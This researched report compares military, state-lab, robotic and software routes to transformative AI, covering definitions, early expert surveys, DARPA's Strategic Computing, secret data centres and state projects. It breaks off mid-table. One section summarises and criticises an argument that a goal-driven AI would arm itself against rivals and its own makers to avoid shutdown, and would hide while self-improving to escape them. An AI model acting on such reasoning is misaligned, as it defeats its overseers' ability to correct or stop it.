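# Where Transformative AI Could Come From First: Military Systems, National Laboratories, Robots or Internet-Connected Software

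## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most writing about it concerns when it might arrive. This report asks whether it would come first from a weapons programme, a government laboratory, a robot, or a program that exists only as software in a data centre, whether or not it is connected to the internet. Its origin would affect who controls it and how an accident or deliberate misuse would unfold.

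In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of "the AGI era". Neither man gave a definition or named a test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compares the model with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's day and notes that none of these tests is generally accepted.

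### Transformative AI and general AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who was then setting priorities for a grant-making foundation. He gave a short version and a long one. The short version is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The long version is a checklist, and meeting any one item is enough:

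- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that is itself AI, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

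Karnofsky noted that neither version strictly implies the other, though he expected anything that met the checklist to meet the short definition too. The bar for transformative AI is very high. In a separate note, the foundation Open Philanthropy distinguished its term from looser talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

General AI, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, whether or not it has yet changed the world. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine attempts to define it precisely. The term began in a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. In the Foresight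 Institute's archived copy of the paper, Gubrud writes that AGI and molecular nanotechnology might both arrive in the first decades of the 21st century. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow from intelligence testing and require an AI to equal a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, each of which counts for a tenth of the score.

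A system could meet the definition of transformative AI before that of general AI, or the reverse. Karnofsky gives the example of a transformative system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science on the scale of the Scientific Revolution, but lacks many other human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes the appeal of the term "transformative AI" to the same possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including one that could carry out long cyber campaigns against power grids and one that could run the whole cycle of AI research without people.

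The reverse order is possible too. Morris and colleagues point out that a system may be technically able to do valuable work and still not do it, for legal, ethical or social reasons. Price could have the same effect. Karnofsky's labour item includes a condition on cost, so a system that matched an educated adult but cost a thousand times an adult's wage would be general and still fail that item.

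The choice between the two terms affects which source seems likely to come first. Karnofsky's checklist includes autonomous weapons, so a weapons programme could produce transformative AI that was not general. Robots gain little from most definitions of general AI, which leave out physical skill. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch on the ground that they are measuring the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". By contrast, one of the tests proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is competent cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a program without a body would automatically fail. Under the other definitions, a robot has an advantage only if having a body helps it to learn, which is a much disputed empirical question.

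How near general AI is also depends on the definition. In September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that general AI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Morris and colleagues graded the models of 2023 as only "emerging" AGI, and reserved "competent" AGI for systems that perform at or above the level of the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, 57% overall and zero for the lasting storage of new information. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival families of definition, observes that a standard requiring parity in every area will fail a system with one such gap, however strong it is elsewhere.

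AI systems have become more capable since then. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and 99.9% when the testers' software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Still, the systems in dispute are all language models, which are software, and companies built them. Anyone who accepts Huang's statement would therefore conclude that general AI came from company-built software, but the origin of transformative AI would remain an open question.

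### How developers make and run a model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so at first the network produces noise. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 0.11 for nine tenths, and zero for certainty. Pretraining lowers the average penalty. Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser's account, that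 predicting tokens well requires absorbing grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or takes actions, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024) gives the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply as an everyday source of such scores. Scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

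All this takes compute, or computing power, which developers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, so a network with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In late 2024, Maykish and colleagues at an American policy group relayed an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that models then in training cost about $1 billion each and that the next generation would cost more than $10 billion. Few organisations can pay that, and the price limits who could build these models more than any other factor.

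Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Further training for a special purpose costs far less than the original run, so an organisation that could not have built the model can still adapt it. Maykish and colleagues also describe two ways to shrink a finished model to help it fit on a smaller machine: deleting weights that contribute little and storing the rest with fewer digits.

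A language model by itself only turns input into output. Developers make it an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, the model outputs an action, the software carries out that action with a tool such as a browser or code editor, and the result goes back to the model as new input. If the tool is a motor controller, the agent can move a robot. An operator can therefore add a body or an internet connection to such a model, or remove either one, after the expensive training is finished.

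### The features of a route

Four features describe how general AI might first appear: who builds it, what it is built for, whether it has a body, and whether it is connected to outside networks. The candidates people usually name specify only one or two of these.

| Candidate | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Military system | Purpose, and sometimes the builder | Body, connection |
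| National laboratory | Builder | Purpose, body, connection |
| Robot | Body | Builder, purpose, connection |
| Internet-connected software | Connection, and the lack of a body | Builder, purpose |

The candidates therefore overlap. A national laboratory could build a military robot, so the probabilities a forecaster gives to the rows of the table need not add up to 100%.

A system's builder and its purpose are easily confused. "Military AI" may mean a system that an armed force develops itself, one that a contractor develops for it, or an ordinary commercial product that it uses. *AI origin question*, a forum post by hairyfigment (2015), sorts possible origins by purpose. Its eight suggestions include a phone assistant, a program that writes advertisements, a stock trader, an artificial programmer and a system that searches data for threats to national security. Of these, only the last clearly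 points to a state. In the first reply, a commenter argued that anyone who knew enough to make such a product generally intelligent by mistake would know enough to do it deliberately, so general AI would most probably come from people trying to build it. OpenAI's charter explicitly states that aim, so on this point the reply has held up better than the list.

Connection is a matter of degree. Boxed AI is at one end, deliberately cut off by its operators from outside networks and machines except for a narrow channel to themselves. An agent with a browser, a bank card and permission to run code on rented servers is at the other. Models that can search the web but change nothing on it fall in between, as do models on closed corporate or government networks with thousands of users. A model may also have learned from the internet without having live access to it, since its developers can collect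 the text first and disconnect the system afterwards.

Technique could serve as a fifth feature, but it does little to distinguish the candidates. Maykish and colleagues sort the paths to AGI by technique into larger language models, new functions such as planning and memory, and advances in the underlying chips, networks and energy supply. A company, a ministry or a robot maker could follow any of these paths.

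These features do not always occur together. Suppose a company pretrains a model on internet text in its own data centre and sells a copy to a defence ministry. The ministry installs it on a classified network, where engineers connect it to a tracked robot that inspects damaged buildings. This is plausible, because armed forces already use company models. The system was built by industry and now has a military purpose, although its makers had no particular purpose in mind. It has a body in the sense that it steers the robot, but its weights sit on a server, and the model may be drafting a logistics report at the same time. It has no internet connection, but it is hardly isolated, because its network reaches many other machines and people.

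Where general AI first appeared depends on when the model became general. If it could already match people across most intellectual tasks when the company finished training it, then general AI first appeared as company software and the ministry was a customer. If it reached that level only after months of further training on the robot's experience inside the classified network, then the first general AI was military, embodied and offline, though built on a commercial model. Control is a separate question, because in both cases the company and the ministry each hold a copy of the original weights and can run it without the other.

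### What "first" can mean

People who ask which route will be first may mean the first system built, the first put to use, or the first to have large effects. These can be different systems from different builders.

For general AI, "first" most naturally means the first system built. Morris and colleagues argue that showing a system can do the required tasks should be enough, and that requiring deployment would add non-technical hurdles such as law and safety. But outsiders may not know which system was built first. Within days of the statements by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. So while commentators argued over whether Astra,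 the released model, was the first AGI, OpenAI already had a stronger one. A government could keep such a secret for longer, so the public record is weaker evidence about who builds first than about who deploys first.

It can also be unclear whether a model counts as deployed, for example when a company uses it for internal research but has not released it to customers.

The short definition of transformative AI, by contrast, includes its effects. A weapons laboratory might build the first general system and lock it away, a company might release a comparable one a year later, and a manufacturer might then put copies of the company's model into millions of machines and change the economy. Each could fairly be called first. If the concern is a system that escapes its makers, the first one built is the one that matters. If the concern is jobs or the balance of power, it is the first with large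 effects.

### What specialists expected in 2009 and 2011

Researchers asked specialists some of these questions well before language models dominated the field. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on general AI in Washington in March 2009. The researchers adapted their questionnaire from similar earlier exercises, particularly one in climate science, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (Baum, 2010). Participants gave a best estimate, and dates at several levels of confidence, for four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a text conversation well enough to pass for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether.

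According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a summary written for a magazine, eleven of the group were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the rest worked at independent AI organisations or at technology firms and other companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research at the time.

One question was whether the first general AIs would have a physical body, a virtual body or only a minimal one. A few participants strongly favoured robotics as the right path in the fairly near term, but the others thought robotics was probably unnecessary.

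Participants also estimated the chance of an outcome bad for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit. Their answers varied widely. Four people put the chance above 60% for all three builders. Only four gave the same figure for each, so most of the group thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Goertzel and colleagues found that some participants' estimates reflected worry about the AI itself, while others' reflected worry about the people who would control it. Who builds the AI clearly matters to the second worry, but it matters to the first only to the extent that some builders are more careful than others.

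The participants also doubted that more money would bring general AI much sooner. When the surveyors asked them to imagine research funding of $100 billion a year, their predicted dates moved by only a few years. (AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that a typing error changed the sum to $1 billion for some respondents.) Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several expected so much money to slow the work, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Baum and colleagues report particular scepticism about funding concentrated in a few approaches. Some participants advised modest grants to many groups rather than a single crash programme like the Manhattan Project, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a well-funded effort that had failed because it followed one paradigm.

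Nearly the opposite happened. Companies concentrated very large sums on one approach, the language model, and it produced the systems people now argue about. In fairness to the participants, nobody in 2009 had a method that turned spending into ability as reliably as pretraining later did. The modern case for large state funding depends on such a method, so the survey is poor evidence against that case.

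The sample is itself a reason for caution. It was only twenty-one people, who had chosen to attend a conference on general AI, a field that one of the surveyors, Ben Goertzel, had helped to found. AI Impacts judged that they were probably far more optimistic about dates than AI researchers at large. Yet their forecast for the Turing test, the milestone that is easiest to check, was if anything too late. Their median date for an even chance of passing it was 2040, and language models already passed some versions when Morris and colleagues wrote. The comparison is loose, because participants did not all have the same version in mind, and the surveyors had steered those who asked towards an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one.

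The AGI-09 question about builders covered how dangerous each would be, but not how likely each was to succeed first. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about likelihood in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). At a conference in January 2011, they collected 35 forms, from about 41% of those present. Respondents divided their probability among industry, academia, the military or government, small groups, open-source projects and anything else. Industry, academia and the military ranked highest, with no statistically significant difference among them. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and of limited reliability. One respondent remarked that government and military AI draws on industry and academia, and Sandberg and Bostrom presumed that a state would quickly take over a breakthrough from either if it looked strategically important.

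## Military systems as the first general AI

When Sandberg and Bostrom polled a conference in 2011, respondents ranked the military alongside industry and academia as a likely builder of human-level AI. The military would be the source only if general AI came out of a programme whose goal it set, and if it funded research that would not otherwise happen. If an army buys a company's model, the company is the source, even if the army uses the model more than anyone else.

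A system is better classed as military by whether it would cease to exist without its military customer than by who built it, since contractors may build both military and civilian systems. By this test, a missile-guidance program is military, but a chatbot that a defence ministry installs on its own network is not, because it would exist anyway.

### The argument for a military origin

The argument that a military programme will produce the first general AI has five premises:

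1. The armed forces of a great power can afford to build it.
2. They have a strong motive, because general AI could give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals.
3. War rewards general ability, since an enemy will look for the situation that a narrow system cannot handle.
4. Armed forces hold data that nobody else has, such as sonar recordings, radar returns and footage from combat.
5. They can keep a programme secret, so the companies' public lead does not prove that no military is ahead.

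Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, add a reason to expect a military programme to move faster than others. A self-improving AI that had to escape its makers would need to hide and rewrite itself at the same time. These tasks conflict, because hiding favours a small, agile program, while self-improvement takes a large one and long periods of undisturbed work. An AI whose owners help it at every stage avoids this problem. They argue that the owners most eager to help would be those who want power over the outside world, and that those owners are probably military.

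The last step is weak, because a company that wants a better product has just as much reason to help its model improve. Turchin and Denkenberger also concede that companies and universities were ahead at the time of writing, and that armed forces have rarely paid for fundamental science. In their account, armed forces are good at seizing a promising line of research and speeding it up, as they did with nuclear weapons, rockets and computers in the 1940s. If so, a military is more likely to take over somebody else's general AI than to invent its own.

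### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

The closest historical test of the argument is an American programme called Strategic Computing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, ran it from 1983 to 1993 with the stated aim of achieving machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), but later withdrew its support. The two historians never got all the records they asked for, though former staff supplied many that they had kept at home.

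Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Shared research facilities formed the base, followed by microchips, new computer designs, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. Progress in each layer would contribute to the one above. The finished machines would run ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human".

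DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not believe he could sell Congress and the armed services a technology pyramid. They wanted products, so he insisted on applications with target dates. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a DARPA manager named Clinton Kelly helped outline three applications that would fit Kahn's technology and interest the services. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, identifies the service each application was meant to please. Roland and Shiman describe what became of the three applications.

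| Application | Intended user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate, an assistant for aircrew | Air Force | Cancelled, after yielding some useful components |
| Battle Management, software for planning operations | Navy | Two working systems for planning and analysis |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robotic vehicle | Army | Cancelled, though a related research vehicle, NavLab, carried on |

The accounts DARPA released to Roland totaled $1,000,417,775.68. Secret money also passed through the budget, but a former DARPA manager told the historians that about as much went out as came in.

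Strategic Computing's work on speech recognition and on understanding ordinary language met or exceeded the goals of 1983. A logistics program called DART helped the American forces so much in the 1991 Gulf War that, by some accounts, it repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. The two most promising technologies, computer vision and expert systems, disappointed most. Vision researchers never found a method that reliably turned millions of data points into a coherent picture, so the land vehicle could not do what the plan promised. Expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists, worked for particular planning jobs, but nobody managed to combine their functions into one general-purpose system. DARPA turned to developing very fast computers for scientific calculation and let Strategic Computing lapse in June 1993.

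Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection". Neither its parts nor its managers' plans fit together. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted. Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led, while Cooper wanted applications to drive it, and both had left by the end of 1985 without resolving the difference. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. The historians' deeper explanation is that the components of machine intelligence had yet to be invented, and their invention could not be scheduled. An agency can plan something like the Apollo spacecraft because the components exist or are within reach.

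This last explanation makes the failure weaker evidence about the present, because pretraining has since filled much of that gap. A military programme that copied the companies' method would not face the problem Kahn could not solve. It might still face Cooper's problem, since a programme that depends on the armed services for support has to offer them something they can use soon.

DARPA also came close to some of what later worked. The most visible success of its Strategic Computing programme was massively parallel computing, in which many processors share one job, as they now do when developers train frontier models. In the late 1980s a movement called "the new connectionism" also influenced the programme. It modelled computers on the connections between brain cells, as neural networks do, but fell out of favour before the programme ended. A state that concentrates its funds has to choose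 a method, and in 1983 DARPA had no good way to tell which one would succeed.

### Military and company spending

Companies have since spent far more on AI than Strategic Computing did. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks the industry, expected investment in AI data centres to pass $300 billion by the end of that year, or about 1% of American GDP. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% and the Apollo programme 0.8%. A data centre costs about $29 billion for each gigawatt of power it can draw. Ignoring inflation, the whole budget of Strategic Computing would buy about 34 megawatts, or roughly 3% of a one-gigawatt site.

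A great power could still afford to compete. The United States spends on the order of a trillion dollars a year on defence, and a military programme would need to match the spending of only one leading company. But most of that money already goes on people, ships, aircraft and fuel. A company can also hope to recover its investment from customers, whom it can serve from the same data centre that trained its model. A secret military model would bring in no revenue, so the budget would have to cover its whole cost every year.

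Few countries other than the United States and China could try to build general AI through their armed forces. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts in late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's average power generation but 90% of Britain's. Britain could still power a single large site, which would use about 9% of its average generation. The American and Chinese armed forces could therefore pay for general AI if their governments made it a priority, but being able to pay for it does not mean they have a programme to build it.

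### Military links among AGI projects in 2020

Just before the boom in language models, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched publications, company databases and code repositories for every active project that aimed at general AI. Their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 72 projects, of which nine had identifiable military connections and two clearly had none. They could not tell whether the other 61 had any, although they thought many probably did not.

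The links they did find were mostly grants for basic research from bodies such as DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research. Two Chinese projects had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The main exceptions were Cyc and Soar. Cyc, an American company's long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, had done terrorism analysis for defence agencies. Soar was a university project whose spin-off company advertised military uses. Fitzgerald and colleagues called these applications largely tactical, the kind that improve existing forces a little. Eight of the nine projects described their aim as intellectual, which suggested that the researchers rather than the military funders were setting the direction.

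A general AI project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency, comes closer to a true military programme. It was included in the group's 2017 survey, but by 2020 it appeared inactive, after its leader left.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing general AI for major strategic purposes. They excluded secret programmes, searched mainly in English, and treated their count of 72 projects as a minimum. Still, their list included the organisations that mattered most later. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were already among the four largest projects, and the researchers identified no military connection for either. Most of the military research money in the survey went to small academic projects that played little part in later AI development.

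### Why military AI is mostly narrow

Armed forces have become more interested in AI since then, and their leaders had already begun to express that interest. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever created AI first would rule the world, which Turchin and Denkenberger interpret as a reference to AI's military power. But a government that wants general AI does not need to build it if a company will sell it.

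The premise that war rewards general ability is strongest for planning and command. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that programs have beaten people at chess and Go, whose rules stay fixed, while commanders have often won wars by breaking what everyone took to be the rules. They also quote a character in a 1959 Stanisław Lem novel who imagines each superpower building an electronic strategist. The character reasons that a machine that plans ten moves ahead always beats one that plans eight or nine, so each side must keep enlarging its own and giving it more control of society. He expected governments to drive this race, but Turchin and Denkenberger note that companies drove it instead.

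The premise is much weaker for weapons. A small attack drone has to hold its course when jamming cuts off satellite navigation, recognise a vehicle, and follow it, all within fractions of a second and on a cheap, battery-powered computer. According to Epoch AI, a single cabinet of the processors in a modern AI data centre is more than two metres tall and draws over 100 kilowatts. Engineers can shrink a model to fit a drone, but this makes it somewhat less capable. They can also connect the drone by radio to a large model elsewhere, but an enemy can jam the radio. Narrow software is also easier to test, because testers can list most of what it is supposed to do. Drone designers therefore have little use for a general system that can also do unrelated tasks, such as drafting contracts or proving theorems.

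The Pentagon's largest new venture in this field, an Autonomous Warfare Command, follows the same logic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, describes it as the American military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November in which planners aim to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027. Establishing the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

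The command's mission is to work with industry to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly, "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment worth more than the drones used to destroy it. Hegseth compared the project to the English longbow at Agincourt, a cheap weapon that defeated expensive armour. Success therefore depends on price, numbers and speed of production. A command with these aims might create a huge market for narrow autonomy while contributing almost nothing to general AI.

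### Armed forces as customers

The Pentagon has mostly bought general-purpose models rather than building its own. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and it later had a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive had put the cost of a single training run at about five times the maximum value of one of these contracts. Contracts of this size pay for access and adaptation, but they are too small to give the Pentagon control over what the companies train next.

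In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including general AI. Such a committee can prepare the armed forces for general AI built elsewhere, and it could also become the first step towards a military programme to build it.

China's armed forces have also used outside technology. In 2024, researchers at Chinese military institutions described an intelligence-analysis tool they had built on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta lets anyone download. The case shows that an army may need to build little itself when capable weights are free. It is weaker evidence of what else the Chinese military may be doing, since researchers do not publish their most sensitive work.

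### Whether military data would give a lead

Armed forces have data that no company can buy, but it is more useful for adapting a model that is already general than for creating one. A model becomes general by training on an enormous range of material, and most military recordings are narrow. Ten thousand hours of sonar will help a model recognise submarines but teach it little about law, chemistry or programming. Classification also keeps much of the material in separate compartments, which makes it hard to combine.

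Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, proposes a division of labour along these lines in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He would leave building the best AI to companies and the White House, and have the Pentagon prepare everything around it. Once intelligence is plentiful, he argues, the scarce resources will be laboratories, factories, test ranges and networks that carry information back from combat. A model may design a better missile in an afternoon, but people still have to build and fire it. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter. After pilots reported its poor range and performance at altitude, engineers fitted a different engine, and the aircraft changed the air war.

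Lavelle wants all the data from a two-hour flight or a two-week submarine mission to reach an American data centre within seconds. He presents this as something the country should start building, so part of the military's supposed data advantage does not yet exist in usable form. If general AI turned out to require long experience of acting in the physical world, test ranges and fleets of drones would matter more. Otherwise, military data gives armed forces a reason to customise company models.

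### Could a programme be secret?

A secret programme would explain why the public record contains so little. Small projects can stay out of public view. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six that had been active in 2017 but had no public presence at the time, some perhaps on purpose. A frontier model would be harder to hide because it needs a very large data centre.

Large data centres are hard to hide. The processors sit so close together that they would overheat without liquid cooling, and the heat has to go outdoors, so rows of big chillers stand next to the buildings, where satellites can photograph them. Construction can involve thousands of workers from several firms, and nobody can vet them all reliably. For these reasons Epoch AI calls the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt". The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth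 with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because permits and company statements alone are not enough.

Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch AI told 404 Media that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). Epoch's published figures allow a rough estimate of what one smaller site could do. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, needs about a gigawatt and can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, so a 100-megawatt site could perform about 2 × 10²⁰. Training Grok 4, xAI's leading model in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If its processors averaged 40% of their top speed, the 100-megawatt site could repeat that run in about ten weeks. The site would cost around $3 billion, which a large defence budget could cover.

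Keeping up would be much harder, because the computing power used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. On that trend, the same site would need about a year to train a model equal to the leading models of mid-2026, and five years to match those of mid-2027. Several small sites could share the work, but connections would be slower and faults more frequent, and each extra site would add workers, suppliers and power lines that might reveal the project.

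Even a perfect map of the buildings would not show whose programs are running inside. Epoch AI admits that it often does not know who uses a given data centre, and that rental deals are sometimes secret. An agency could rent part of a commercial site under another name. The map is also far from complete. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 13 American sites that it first tracked held only about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025. Much of the rest was presumably in ordinary sites that nobody had yet mapped, but it is large enough to include a modest secret project.

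The physical evidence therefore counts heavily against the possibility that a military has secretly overtaken the companies by using their own method on a larger scale in unnoticed data centres. It does not count against a secret programme that takes a finished model, whether bought, downloaded or stolen, and trains it further on classified data. That needs far less computing power, and the result might be general AI with a secret military purpose, although most of its ability would have come from a company. Satellites also would not reveal a new method that needed only a small fraction of today's computing power. A military laboratory might discover such a method, but it has no obvious advantage in doing so, and companies with thousands of researchers are looking for the same savings.

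### The reverse argument: general AI that turns military

Turchin and Denkenberger mainly argue the reverse, that a general AI built for peaceful purposes would tend to become a military one. They assume the AI's goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole Earth, and such goals will conflict with what others want. The AI's possible opponents include its own makers, who might switch it off, governments, other teams close to building an AI, and any AIs that already exist. To protect its goals, the AI needs the means to defeat all of them. This holds even if the goals are kind, because an AI that wants to protect everyone must be able to stop any rival that would harm them.

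Turchin and Denkenberger define "military" broadly, as any means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation, so hacking and propaganda count as well as bombs. They also fear that preparing for conflict would crowd out an AI's original purpose. They compare this to the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives and then spent enormous sums on arms.

How much force an AI would need depends on its lead over rivals. An AI vastly stronger than everyone else might win with hardly any visible force, but one with rivals close behind would have to arm. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams finishing at random times within a year, which puts the first two about eight hours apart. They acknowledge that most real teams are working on narrow AI. With only five serious contenders, the same calculation gives a gap of about ten weeks. Whether that is a long lead depends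 on how fast the leading system improves.

The argument is weakest at its starting point, Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that an AI with no aim of world domination would probably affect events too little to matter. A system that did most paid work on request, and had no goal beyond finishing each task, would meet Karnofsky's test for transformative AI and have no reason to arm. Even an AI with sweeping goals might trade rather than arm. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves quote a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which rational agents cooperate for as long as that gains them more than taking resources by force. An AI weaker than the world's governments would often gain more by cooperating.

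A more persuasive version of the argument depends on how governments would react, and doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a private project to build an AI of overwhelming power could look like a weapon to other countries, whatever its owners intended. A government that expected to lose the race might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The project's own government might take it over for the same reason. Either response would give a commercial system a military role.

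## National laboratories and state-run projects

A government can also pursue general AI outside its armed forces, through a science ministry, a national laboratory or a new agency. Its role can range from funding outside research to owning the computers, directing the staff and keeping the model's weights. Whether the state would count as "first" depends on that role.

### Degrees of state involvement

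Grants are the lightest form of state involvement. An agency pays a university or company for research, and the recipients mostly choose the method and keep what they make. The military links that Fitzgerald and colleagues found among AGI projects in 2020 were largely grants. If a team with a grant built the first general AI, the state would have helped pay for it but have no special control over it.

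In a partnership, the government supplies something the company lacks, such as scientific data, land, electricity or a guaranteed purchase, and the company trains the model. The government can influence the model through what it supplies, but the company usually decides the model's size and holds the weights.

In a merged national project, the government brings the computers and researchers of several companies under one plan, by agreement or compulsion, to work on one model. In a state-built project, a government laboratory trains the model itself.

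Merged projects and state-built ones are hard to tell apart, at least in the United States. The army directed the Manhattan Project, but the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. Contractors still operate all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Even so, the atomic bomb was a state project because the government chose the goal, paid for the work and kept the weapons. Similarly, the state counts as the first developer of transformative AI if a government decides what the project trains and controls the weights, whoever employs the researchers. Merged and state-built projects meet this test, but grants and ordinary partnerships don't.

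If a government merged the companies after one of them had already built a general model, that company would still have been the first to build one, although the state might be the first to use general AI on a large scale.

### When money can buy general AI

A large state project makes sense only if money can speed up the work. Levin and Maas (2020) asked in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* how anyone could tell when general AI was a "Manhattan Project" away. They called the period after the key theoretical breakthroughs the "runway", when the remaining problems are clear enough for a huge engineering effort to build general AI within several years.

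Whether a field has reached its runway depends on what they call the problem's surface area, meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Their example is nuclear physics in 1932. Even if the American government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of the atom that year, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which problems to work on. By 1942 physicists had a list of problems that separate teams could work on, including enriching uranium and shaping explosives.

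In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely approaching its "runway", the point from which a large, well-funded project could achieve general intelligence, but still needed more basic research. They allowed that AI might already be there, if making language models larger was enough. They also thought there might never be a runway, because one cheap and unexpected discovery would suddenly make existing computers and programs generally intelligent. In that case a big budget would be of little use, and a small team could be first.

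They proposed six signs that money could buy progress. Most of them look much stronger now than they did in 2020.

| Sign | What to look for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | A clear goal and a list of sub-problems that add up to it | Partial: tests reveal gaps, but researchers disagree about the goal |
| Production function | Good estimates of how results improve with compute and data | Good for predicting text, weaker for useful abilities |
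| Capital | Progress that depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Largely present |
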